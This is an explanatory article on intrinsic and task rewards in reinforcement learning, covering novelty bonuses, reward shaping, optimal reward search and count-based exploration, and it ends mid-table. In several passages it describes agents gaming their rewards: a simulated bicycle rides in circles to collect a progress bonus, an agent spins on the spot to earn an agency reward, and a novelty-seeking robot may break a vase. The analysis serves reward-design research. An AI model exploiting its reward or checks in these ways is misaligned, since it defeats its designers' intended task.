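# Intrinsic rewards and task rewards in reinforcement learning: exploration and catastrophic failure

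## Task rewards, intrinsic rewards and catastrophes: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision it receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Usually the designer bases the reward on how well the program does a task, such as scoring points in a game or answering a question correctly. Since the early 1990s researchers have also trained programs on intrinsic rewards, which the program computes from its own experience, such as a bonus for reaching a place it has rarely visited. These rewards are mainly meant to improve exploration. It is less settled whether they also make a program less likely to do something disastrous.

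### A robot looking for its charger

A cleaning robot starts somewhere in a flat and has to find its charger. The robot's control program is the *agent* and the flat is its *environment*. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and battery level. An *action* is a choice open to the agent, here a step in one of four directions. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. An *episode* is one run, which ends when the robot docks, runs out of battery or falls down the stairs. A new run then begins.

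Docking pays a reward of 1 and every other step pays 0. What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, with a smaller weight on later ones:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ = 0.99 makes a final reward of 1 worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the shorter route is better. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The quantity 1 − γ can also represent the probability that the run ends at the next step, which gives the agent a horizon of roughly 100 steps when γ = 0.99. The *value* of a state is the average return that a policy earns from that state onwards.

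Value estimates let one reward guide many earlier decisions. After the robot has docked a few times, its estimated value rises for the doorway next to the charger, then for the hallway leading to that doorway, and any step that raises the estimate works as a small reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, compares this with an early move in backgammon that sets up an advance much later. A program with good value estimates can reinforce the move as soon as it makes it. But the process needs a first reward. Before the first docking, the robot has received only zeros, so its estimates give it no reason to choose the hallway over the wall.

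The problem of exploration is how an agent should divide its steps between actions it estimates to be good and actions whose results it does not yet know. The simplest method, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Random steps cover distance slowly because the agent keeps changing direction. Suppose a robot could reach its charger by only one sequence of 15 moves. If it chose among four directions at random, it would find that sequence about once in a billion attempts (4¹⁵). In a real flat the odds are better, since many routes lead to the same room, but tasks that give a reward only after a long sequence of actions are common, and much of reinforcement learning deals with them.

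### Where a reward comes from and how often it informs

A *sparse* reward is zero at almost every step, while a *dense* reward gives information at most steps. Task rewards and intrinsic rewards can each be sparse or dense. The charging robot could have a dense task reward if a designer who knew where the charger was rewarded the robot at each step for getting closer to it. This would still be a task reward because it scores the job. An intrinsic reward can also become sparse. A bonus for unfamiliar rooms comes at nearly every step on the first morning but has shrunk to almost nothing a week later, when the robot has been everywhere many times. Intrinsic rewards can help most when they are dense and the task reward is sparse, which is a common arrangement.

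A human wrote the code for both rewards, so it is hard to tell them apart by their source. According to Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, an intrinsic reward uses only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden properties of the environment. Under a definition in the survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing different stimuli, whatever they mean. In the flat, the robot receives a reward of 1 each time it docks, whether it is the first time or the hundredth, because the designer wants it charged. Its bonus for visiting the balcony depends on how often it has already been there.

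Barto doubts that a clean line exists between task rewards and intrinsic rewards. Even the reward signal for food arises inside an animal's nervous system, and he proposes a continuum based on how directly a behaviour serves survival and reproduction. His argument is about evolved creatures. For an engineered agent, a workable test is whether the reward is calculated from the outcome of the job or from the agent's record of experience and its model of the world.

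Many task rewards are both sparse and broad. A *broad task reward* is one score for an overall outcome, such as winning the game or keeping the battery alive for a week. It doesn't show which steps produced the result, and it leaves out everything that doesn't affect the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the direct route is quicker, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from at steps where the task reward is zero, but it doesn't make up for what the task reward leaves out. An agent rewarded for novelty may even earn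 reward for breaking the vase, because the result is new to it.

In most applications the agent trains on a weighted sum of the two rewards:

r = r_task + β r_intrinsic

The number β is the *bonus weight*. Suppose docking earns a task reward of 1 and the first visit to any room earns an intrinsic reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, if β = 0.1, visiting ten new rooms is worth as much as docking once. If β = 2, visiting a single new room is worth more than docking, so the robot explores even when its battery is low. The learning algorithm doesn't need to change, because it receives only the sum. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* notes that designers can also drop the task reward and train on the intrinsic reward alone. The formula doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the sum is also the best policy for the task. Any conflict between the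 two fades if the intrinsic reward shrinks as the agent learns, but may otherwise persist.

### Kinds of intrinsic reward

A *novelty bonus* is larger for states the agent has visited less often. If there are few states, the agent can count its visits to each one and reduce the bonus as the count rises. Murphy describes a version that also counts the actions taken in each state, so an untried action in a familiar state still earns a bonus.

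In *prediction-error curiosity*, the agent trains a model to predict what it will observe next, and the reward is the size of the model's error. Large errors often coincide with novelty, but not always. A new guest room that looks exactly like the last three is easy to predict, while a playroom where children keep moving the toys stays hard to predict even after a thousand visits.

*Information gain* rewards an observation for how much it changes the agent's model of the environment. A fair die shows how this differs from prediction error. No model can predict the next throw, so the error never goes away. But after a few hundred throws, the model has settled on a one-in-six chance for each face and another throw hardly changes it, so the information gain is close to zero. Information gain takes more computation, because the agent has to track how uncertain its model is.

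*Empowerment* is a reward for how much the agent's actions determine what happens next. In Belikov's small grid world, an agent in the central cell can reach four different cells with its four moves, which amounts to two bits of control. An agent in a dead end, where most moves change nothing, has less. Unlike novelty, empowerment does not fade with repeated visits, because it depends only on the place, the laws of the environment and the available actions. An agent that maximises empowerment tends to avoid getting trapped, which seems safe, but Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment to keep agents out of positions from which they could do great damage. They also pointed out that it measures precision of control and ignores the size of the consequences, so a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as one bit, the same as a light switch. A crude penalty could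 also encourage damage, since an agent could lower its empowerment by smashing a vase now and so losing the option of breaking it later.

*Surprise minimisation* rewards the agent for reaching states that resemble those it has already experienced, which is roughly the opposite of a novelty bonus. In a quiet flat, it would teach the robot to sit still in a corner. It is interesting only in environments where sitting still leads to disruption.

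The term "intrinsic reward" therefore covers signals that can push an agent in opposite directions. A good or bad result with one signal does not necessarily hold for the others.

### From hungry rats to curious programs

Psychologists studied intrinsic motivation before reinforcement learning researchers did. In Clark Hull's theory, influential in the mid-twentieth century, all motivation came from bodily needs, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, or from things an animal had learned to associate with them. Barto describes findings that did not fit this theory. Under some conditions, hungry rats preferred exploring an unfamiliar space to eating. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any food reward. Animals would even cross electrified grids to reach somewhere new, an early hint that curiosity can conflict with self-protection.

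Two explanations from that period still shape the computational work. Robert White argued in 1959 that animals have a basic urge towards competence, the ability to deal effectively with their surroundings. Daniel Berlyne thought that situations arouse interest through their novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity. He held that moderate levels of these properties are the most attractive, because completely familiar things are boring and completely strange ones are aversive.

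Jürgen Schmidhuber's first algorithm for curiosity, from around 1990, rewarded an agent whenever its model of the world made a wrong prediction. As the model learned from the error, the reward would shrink and the agent would move on, which he described as boredom. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) noted that where the environment is partly random, the errors never shrink and the agent stays put. He therefore added a second module that learns how wrong the world model is likely to be, and made the curiosity reward the *change* in that estimate, so that the agent was rewarded only where the model was improving. He added this term to the externally defined reward without a weight, in effect setting β = 1.

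He tested the idea in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where there was something to learn. This result comes from one small artificial setting, and the experiment measured the quality of the model without testing whether the agent got better at a task.

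In the 2000s Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan brought the approach to robotics. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* credits them and their colleague Verena Hafner with the idea of curiosity as a drive to maximise learning progress, which is close to Schmidhuber's second version. Oudeyer and Kaplan also sorted the growing number of proposals by reward formula into three classes, including knowledge-based and competence-based rewards. The survey *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes knowledge-based rewards as depending on how well the agent can model its environment. The disagreement behind these two classes continues. Schmidhuber treats better prediction as the purpose of curiosity. Barto, who follows White, holds that prediction is useful only because it helps an agent to control things, and that an agent should therefore collect reusable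 skills.

### Three things called catastrophic

The word "catastrophic" has at least three uses in reinforcement learning research, and a method can do well in one sense and badly in another. From here on, a *catastrophe* is a state that is harmful or cannot be undone, and that a good policy would almost never enter. For the robot, the catastrophe is ending up at the bottom of the stairs.

The robot may land there during training. An agent explores by taking actions whose consequences it does not yet understand, and Amodei and colleagues warn that a bad choice in the real world can destroy the agent or trap it. Common methods such as ε-greedy do nothing to prevent this. They think more systematic exploration could be worse, because an agent that consistently pursues a bad plan may get into more trouble than one that occasionally acts at random. Engineers often write safeguards by hand, such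 as a helicopter controller that overrides the learned policy whenever the machine comes too close to the ground. This works as long as the designers know all the dangers beforehand.

The robot may also fall down the stairs after training has ended, when it is following the finished policy. The number of falls during training need not predict the number afterwards. A robot that falls a thousand times in a simulator, where a fall only means a restart, may learn to be very careful. If a robot never goes near the stairs during training, it will have no falls on record, but it will also have learned nothing about stairs.

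*Catastrophic forgetting* is a fault in the learning process. When a neural network trains on new data, the adjustments can overwrite what it learned from earlier data. For example, a robot that has learned to avoid the stairs may forget to avoid them after a month of practising in the kitchen. Forgetting is harmless in itself, but it can cause a fall during later training or afterwards, so it counts as a possible cause of catastrophes rather than as a catastrophe.

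Researchers can test whether intrinsic rewards improve exploration and whether they reduce catastrophes, but the two claims need different evidence. The evidence for better exploration is *coverage*, meaning how much of the set of reachable states and actions the agent's experience includes, together with how soon the agent finds a rare task reward and how well it then does the task. Testing the claim about catastrophes requires counting the harmful states the agent enters, separately for the training period and for the finished policy. Better exploration is not evidence of fewer catastrophes, because a robot that explores a whole flat also explores the stairs, where it can fall.

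## A foraging agent and a bicycle: when the task reward is not the best one to learn from

An agent that trains on a task reward plus an intrinsic reward is maximising something its designer doesn't want for its own sake. If the agent could work out the best policy for any reward, there would be no reason to add the intrinsic one, because the task reward alone would give the best result on the task. But real agents have little time, limited memory and often a poor model of their environment. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which reward helps such an agent most.

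### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, keep two quantities apart. *Fitness* scores an agent's whole lifetime and corresponds to the task score. The reward is the number the agent learns from at each step, and it need not resemble fitness at all. To find the *optimal reward*, the designer gives a candidate reward to a learner, runs many lifetimes in environments drawn from some set, and averages the fitness. The designer then does the same for every other candidate and keeps the one with the highest average:

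r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime spent learning from the reward r, F is the fitness function, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The history depends on the learner, so different learners may have different optimal rewards.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal reward can never do worse than a reward that copies fitness, provided the copy is among the candidates. The experiments can show how much better the optimal reward does and which behaviour it encourages. The fitness function F could be any function of the agent's history, including one that subtracts points for harm, but in both papers' experiments it counts only food.

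### Food, water and boxes

The Hungry-Thirsty environment is a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another. Their locations stay fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps but differ from one lifetime to the next. Eating satisfies the agent's hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After each drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step, so the agent has to go back and forth between the two corners.

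The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each state and updates it after every step. It chooses actions by the ε-greedy rule. Each candidate reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 when it was thirsty but not hungry, and 0.5 when it was neither.

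A hungry agent therefore loses an extra 0.04 per step when it is also thirsty, although thirst doesn't appear in the fitness function. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included a thirst penalty of this kind. Fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties gave any advantage. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but it then stayed near the water and ate too little.

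The penalty for thirst would be unnecessary if the agent had unlimited time. Q-learning eventually finds the best policy in a grid like this one, and an agent rewarded only for eating would learn to drink as well, because drinking makes the next meal possible. But the value estimates first have to spread backwards from the food, through the gaps in the walls, to the water in another corner. Every meal the agent misses in the meantime lowers its lifetime fitness. The penalty lowers the agent's reward as soon as it is thirsty, wherever the water is.

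The small negative values for hunger also helped by encouraging exploration. The agent's initial estimates are close to zero. If each hungry step gives a negative reward, the estimates for actions the agent has tried soon fall below zero, so it turns to untried actions, much as it would with a novelty bonus. Rewards that gave zero for every hungry step could not have this effect, which is how Singh and colleagues explain why those rewards performed very poorly.

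In a second experiment, the grid contained two boxes. A closed box held food, which escaped one step after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat immediately after opening it. In one version, there was no food during the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best of about 54,000 rewards still gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward when a box was half-open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). With this reward, the agent learned to find and open boxes while they were empty, and it ate at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared. An agent with a fitness-based reward began to learn the connection between boxes and food only then. This is probably the clearest case in the two papers of an intrinsic reward for play. The reward also had to be balanced carefully, because under some other rewards the agent kept both boxes open even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

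### A bird with the wrong model

More time would have helped the agents in these two grids, but in the 2010 foraging experiment the learner's main problem was a wrong assumption about its environment. The agent, drawn as a bird, lives for 10,000 steps in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can detect it only from the same cell. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

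The bird counts what has followed each action in each observed situation, builds a model from the counts, and computes the best plan for that model at every step. The model treats the current observation as a complete description of the world. It therefore cannot represent that the bird has just found a corridor empty, and it predicts food in places where the bird has found food before.

Singh and colleagues compared three rewards over 200 sampled environments. With a reward only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in its lifetime. With no reward, it moved at random and ate 60.5. The best reward in their search gave 0.147 for eating plus 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. With this reward, it ate 408.7 worms.

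In the notation r = r_task + β r_intrinsic, this is a bonus weight β of about 6.7. The bird gets more reward for an action it has not taken for two steps than for eating a worm. It still eats well, because the bonus leads it through all three corridors and the small reward for eating is enough to make it stop for the worm. A bonus based on total visits would shrink over the 10,000 steps, but this one recovers whenever the bird stays away from a place for a while. That helps because the worm keeps moving for the bird's whole life.

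These gains don't account for the computation needed to find the reward. The search in the box experiment simulated many lifetimes for each of about 54,000 candidate rewards. Singh and colleagues compare this search to evolution, which can spread the work over generations. An engineer who has to train one agent once would gain nothing from the method unless the reward carried over from earlier tasks.

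### When people choose the numbers

Engineers mostly find rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how well this works in the Hungry-Thirsty grid. They gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning one hour to choose the four reward values, a learning algorithm and its settings. The first 12 participants struggled with the 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a 4 × 4 version. The task score was the number of steps without hunger in a 200-step episode.

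To check a submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for it and compared its task score with that of a policy computed from the task reward. This test ignores the learner's limits and checks only whether the reward describes the right task. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% passed, so 53% of the participants had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout.

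One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. The best policy for this reward is to drink for ever, because the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. It can stand next to the water and collect 0.3 at most steps, while a trip to the food exposes it to a long thirsty walk back at −1 per step. The numbers look sensible as grades for the four situations, and most participants (83%) described grading states in this way. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

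Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*, which here means that a reward suits one learning algorithm or setting but does worse than another reward across a wider range. They could assess this for 22 participants, who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that clearly outperformed their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that led to about 138,000 steps without hunger over a training run and submitted one that led to about 1,000 under the same algorithm. The criterion is rather strict, since doing worse under a single algorithm was enough to count as overfitting.

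A separate computer experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by the task score that Q-learning achieved with them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. This fits the definition of the optimal reward, which depends on the learner, but it also means that a reward tuned for one learner may be of little use to another. The unmodified task reward was sometimes the best choice, ranking first among 107 candidates for both A2C and PPO, two common algorithms that adjust the policy directly. All the algorithms available to the participants could learn from the unmodified reward, yet 97% of the participants changed it.

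### A bicycle that rode in circles

A reward for partial progress towards a goal can change the task without the designer noticing. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while steering it to a goal. The project is best known for an early failure, in which the agent received a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start, earning reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and losing none on the other half.

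*Shaping* is the usual name for extra rewards that guide an agent towards a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known faults of this kind to the form of the added reward and showed which form avoids them. The designer first gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

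F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. To see why this addition is harmless, take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted extra rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as T grows. If the run ends, the designer sets Φ to zero in every final state, and the term disappears as well. The new return is therefore

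G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

where G is the return from the task reward alone. The difference depends only on the starting state. Whatever the agent does from there, it gains or loses the same amount, so a policy that was best before is still best.

For example, suppose the bicycle starts 10 metres from the goal, moves in to 8 metres and returns to where it started, taking four steps in total. The first bonus gives 1 for each metre of progress and nothing for moving away, while the shaping reward uses Φ = −distance and γ = 1.

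| Step | Distance to goal | Bonus for progress only | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 → 9 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 9 → 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 8 → 9 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 9 → 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | | +2 | 0 |

With the first bonus, a thousand loops yield 2,000, while riding straight to the goal yields 10 plus the goal reward. Discounting weakens the incentive to loop but does not remove it. With γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth about 50 and the direct route about 9.6 without the goal reward, so the goal reward would have to be roughly 45 for the direct route to be better than this loop. Under shaping with γ = 0.99, the extra rewards add up to exactly 10 in both cases, so which is better depends only on the task reward.

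Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Later work, including *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), extended this result by characterising all the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

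Ordinary novelty bonuses don't have the required form. Suppose the agent receives 1/√N on entering a cell for the Nth time. A loop through four new cells then earns 4 on the first round, 2.8 on the second and 2.3 on the third, whereas with a fixed potential and γ = 1 every closed loop sums to zero. The bonus depends on the agent's past as well as its current move, so the same step earns different amounts at different times. As long as the bonus remains large enough, it can therefore change which policy is best. Researchers have since built novelty bonuses that fit the shaping form.

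Singh and colleagues see the guarantee as a limitation. They cite a result by Eric Wiewiora that shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different initial value estimates, which further learning gradually overwrites. In the box experiment, the effect of a shaping reward for opening boxes would have had to last through 10,000 steps without food. The foraging bird is a harder case, because the best policy for the task reward, according to its model, is the one that gets it stuck. It needs a reward that permanently changes what it tries to do. The theorem ensures that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but many agents can't find that policy.

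### Learning the intrinsic reward

Exhaustive search is possible when four numbers define a reward, but not when a neural network computes the reward from screen images. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced the search with gradient steps. Their agent has one network for the policy, with parameters θ, and another for the intrinsic reward, with parameters η. After each stretch of experience the algorithm makes two updates. It first changes θ so as to increase the weighted sum of task reward and intrinsic reward, which gives a new policy θ′. It then changes η so as to increase the task reward alone, using the chain rule:

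∇_η J_task = ∇_θ′ J_task · ∇_η θ′

The last factor measures how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have changed the new policy. The factor before it measures whether that change in policy would raise J_task, the expected return from the task reward. Their product gives the direction in which to adjust η. The learned signal is therefore only loosely intrinsic, since the agent computes it from its own observations and actions but the task score determines what it rewards.

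Zheng and colleagues tested the method, built on A2C, on 15 Atari video games. The agent with learned rewards scored higher than plain A2C on all 15 and by more than 10% on nine. It also beat a simple alternative, a small constant bonus for every step survived, on all but two games. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because for each game they tried six bonus weights and four values of another setting and reported the best result, while plain A2C ran with its default settings.

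A second test, with no such tuning for individual tasks, used five simulated robots that had to learn to move. The agents received their task reward in a lump every 20 steps. With PPO as the underlying algorithm, learned rewards helped on four robots but did worse than the task reward alone on Ant, a four-legged robot. On three of the five, an agent trained only on the learned reward did about as well as one trained on the sum of the learned and task rewards.

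A lump of reward every 20 steps is still frequent compared with the reward from a charger that the robot has never found. If the task reward has always been zero, the gradient for η carries no information, so the method can't guide an agent to its first reward. It also accounts for the effect of only one policy update. Nothing would have led it to encourage opening boxes during the 10,000 steps without food.

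Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, went back to searching over whole training runs, but with a much smaller set of choices. He fixed three extra rewards by hand and let evolutionary algorithms decide how their weights should change during training. The first was a novelty bonus of 1/√N. The second, which he calls agency, gave 1 whenever the agent's position, direction or load changed. The third, reactivity, was larger the closer the agent was to the goal, so it was in effect a dense task reward. Fifteen numbers described each schedule. Each algorithm started with 12 candidates, trained an agent from scratch on each and bred new candidates for 15 generations, selecting by task reward alone. He then retrained with the best schedule from each search on ten random seeds.

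In a small grid where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, agents with the task reward alone averaged 0.668 out of 1. The four evolved schedules averaged between 0.672 and 0.744. In a second grid, one evolved schedule reached 0.902, against 0.871 for the task reward alone, and another fell to 0.755. The remaining two averaged 0.266 because their agents scored zero on seven of the ten seeds. In all four evolved schedules, novelty started with the largest of the three weights.

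Three schedules that Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba designed by hand for comparison did badly. Two scored zero in both grids, and the third scored zero in one. He concludes that the timing of the weights matters. Another possible cause, which he did not test, is the problem seen with the bicycle. An agent can earn the full agency reward indefinitely by turning on the spot, because it changes direction at every step. It can also keep earning the reactivity reward by waiting beside the goal, and that reward would stop if it finished the task.

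The gains are also hard to tell from chance. Scores varied between seeds by about as much as the best schedule improved on the task reward, and he ran no significance tests because ten seeds seemed too few. In the second grid, two of the algorithms found schedules with the three weights in the same proportions, but their agents averaged 0.902 and 0.755. That gap is almost five times the best schedule's lead over the task reward alone.

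## A chain of states: why a novelty bonus finds a distant reward

Zheng and colleagues' method needs at least one task reward before it can learn a useful intrinsic reward. A novelty bonus can guide the agent before then, because it depends only on where the agent has been and what it has tried. Researchers often show this advantage with a chain of states, which is small enough to work through on paper but almost impossible to solve by random exploration.

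### Twenty correct actions in a row

The chain has 20 states, numbered 0 to 19, with two actions, A and B, in each. One action moves the agent to the next state and the other sends it back to state 0. The advancing action is A in some states and B in others, and the agent has to find out which. Advancing from state 19 ends the episode with a task reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. An episode lasts 20 steps, so the agent gets the reward only if all 20 actions advance it.

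An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. The ε-greedy method does no better, because all value estimates are zero until the first reward, so the "best" action is chosen arbitrarily. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) uses a similar chain to show that ε-greedy needs exponentially many episodes. The same holds for Boltzmann exploration, which chooses actions more often the higher their estimated value. In a variant from *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), moving towards the reward also incurs a penalty, so the agent has a reason to avoid the only direction that leads to the reward.

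Now suppose the agent remembers what each action did. In every episode it follows the actions it knows to be correct until it reaches a state with an untried action, and then tries it. An episode can fail only if the agent takes a wrong action it has never taken before. There are 20 wrong actions, so the agent succeeds by the 21st episode at the latest. If it uses the steps left over after a mistake to test more actions, it needs only 15 episodes even when every first guess is wrong.

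| States in the chain | Random actions: average episodes to first success | Planning towards untried actions: most episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 31 |

Each extra state doubles the work for the random agent and adds at most one episode for the planning agent.

### How the bonus travels back along the chain

The planning agent assumes that one try reveals everything about an action. This is true in the chain, but in most environments the same action can have different results, so the agent needs several tries. The count bonus handles this by rewarding an action according to how often the agent has already taken it in that state:

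bonus = β / √N(s, a)

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β is the bonus weight. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 after one try, 0.5 after four, 0.1 after 100 and 0.01 after 10,000. The formula uses a square root because the error in an average of N independent observations typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus is therefore roughly a margin of error for what the agent knows about that action.

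Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, built the bonus into an algorithm called MBIE-EB. The agent records the average reward R̂ and the observed frequencies T̂ of the next states for each action, and computes its value estimates from

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β / √N(s, a)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. An untried action has no data, so its estimate is 1/(1 − γ), the largest return possible if no reward exceeds 1.

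Suppose γ = 0.95 and the agent has tried both actions in states 0 to 9 but neither in state 10. Each untried action has an estimated value of 20. If we ignore the small bonuses on familiar actions, advancing from state 9 is worth 0.95 × 20 = 19, advancing from state 8 is worth 18.05, and so on back to state 0, where advancing is worth about 12.0. Taking the wrong action in state 0 only wastes a step, so it is worth 0.95 × 12.0, about 11.4. The agent therefore takes ten correct actions in a row to reach state 10, although it has never received a task reward.

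The estimate of 20 is far too high, since the most reward the agent can collect in the chain is 1. The error corrects itself because it leads the agent to try the action, and the data from trying it replace the guess. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

Without value learning, the bonus would be almost useless here. If γ were 0, the agent would consider only the bonuses for its next action, so it would always take the action it had tried less often. It would advance on half of its visits to each state, and only about one in 1,024 of its departures from state 0 would reach state 10, no better than acting at random.

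The count bonus can slow learning in a predictable environment. In state 0 the wrong action is worth only 0.6 less than the correct one, so if β is large, the bonus left after one try can lead the agent to repeat the mistake, and it may need more than 21 episodes. But the bonus shrinks with every repetition, and so does any conflict with the task reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) treats the count as a measure of the uncertainty that more data can remove, which is close to the idea behind information gain.

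### The guarantee for count bonuses

Strehl and Littman proved that MBIE-EB works in any environment with a finite number of states S and actions A. With high probability, the agent's policy is within α of the best possible return from its current state at all but about

S²A / (α³(1 − γ)⁶)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The poor steps can come at any time, because the agent may take a long time to reach some part of the environment and will make mistakes when it gets there.

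The proof combines optimism with counting. If β is large enough, the agent's estimates are almost certainly never below the true values of the best policy. At any step, either the agent's current plan has a reasonable chance of reaching an action it has tried too few times to model accurately, or the agent will probably stay among actions it has tried often enough. The first case can't happen indefinitely, because there are only S × A combinations of state and action and each needs a limited number of tries. In the second case, the agent's model is accurate where it matters, so the plan is worth about as much as the agent estimates. That estimate is at least as high as the value of the best policy, so the plan must be close to the best.

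The formula is polynomial in S, A, 1/α and 1/(1 − γ), whereas the time random exploration takes grows exponentially with the length of the chain. For the 20-state chain with γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, however, the formula gives about 50 trillion steps, while an agent acting at random would find the reward after about 21 million. If 1/(1 − γ) grows with the length of the chain, the formula gives a smaller number than random exploration only for chains of more than about 50 states. Strehl and Littman describe it as the best bound they could prove and expect better results in practice. The best lower bound they knew of on the number of steps any algorithm needs in the worst case is only about 8,000 for the 20-state example. The theorem is therefore good evidence that count bonuses avoid exponential search, but it gives little indication of how long a particular agent will need.

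### Exploring before anyone has named the task

The chain agent's search didn't depend on the task reward. Once it has tried all 40 actions, it has a complete map of the chain. If the designer then moves the reward to state 7, or wants the agent to visit state 12 first, the agent can work out the best policy without taking another step. The coverage argument for intrinsic rewards is that experience of every reachable state and action can be used for tasks that nobody had specified when the agent collected it. Random experience is much less useful here, because only about 6 in 1,000 random episodes contain the ten correct actions in a row that lead to state 10.

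Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a formal version of this argument in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their agent first explores without task reward for a number of episodes, each H steps long. It is then given any number of reward functions and must compute a near-optimal policy for each from the data it has already collected. An adversary who has seen the data may even choose the reward functions.

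Their algorithm replaces the missing task with many small artificial ones. For each state and each step of the episode, it creates a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then uses an existing learning algorithm to train policies to reach that state. Once there, the agent acts at random so that it tries every action. The algorithm then runs all these policies in random order, records what happens, and estimates the probability of each next state.

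Some states are nearly impossible to reach, so collecting data on them could take arbitrarily long. The algorithm can ignore a state if no policy reaches it with a probability of more than about α/(2SH²), because such states hardly affect the return. For every other state and action, no policy would visit the pair more than 2SAH times as often as it appears in the exploration data. This bound makes the idea of coverage precise. The data must adequately sample every state and action that some task might make important, though not equally often.

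The table compares the number of episodes in different settings, ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

| Setting | Episodes |
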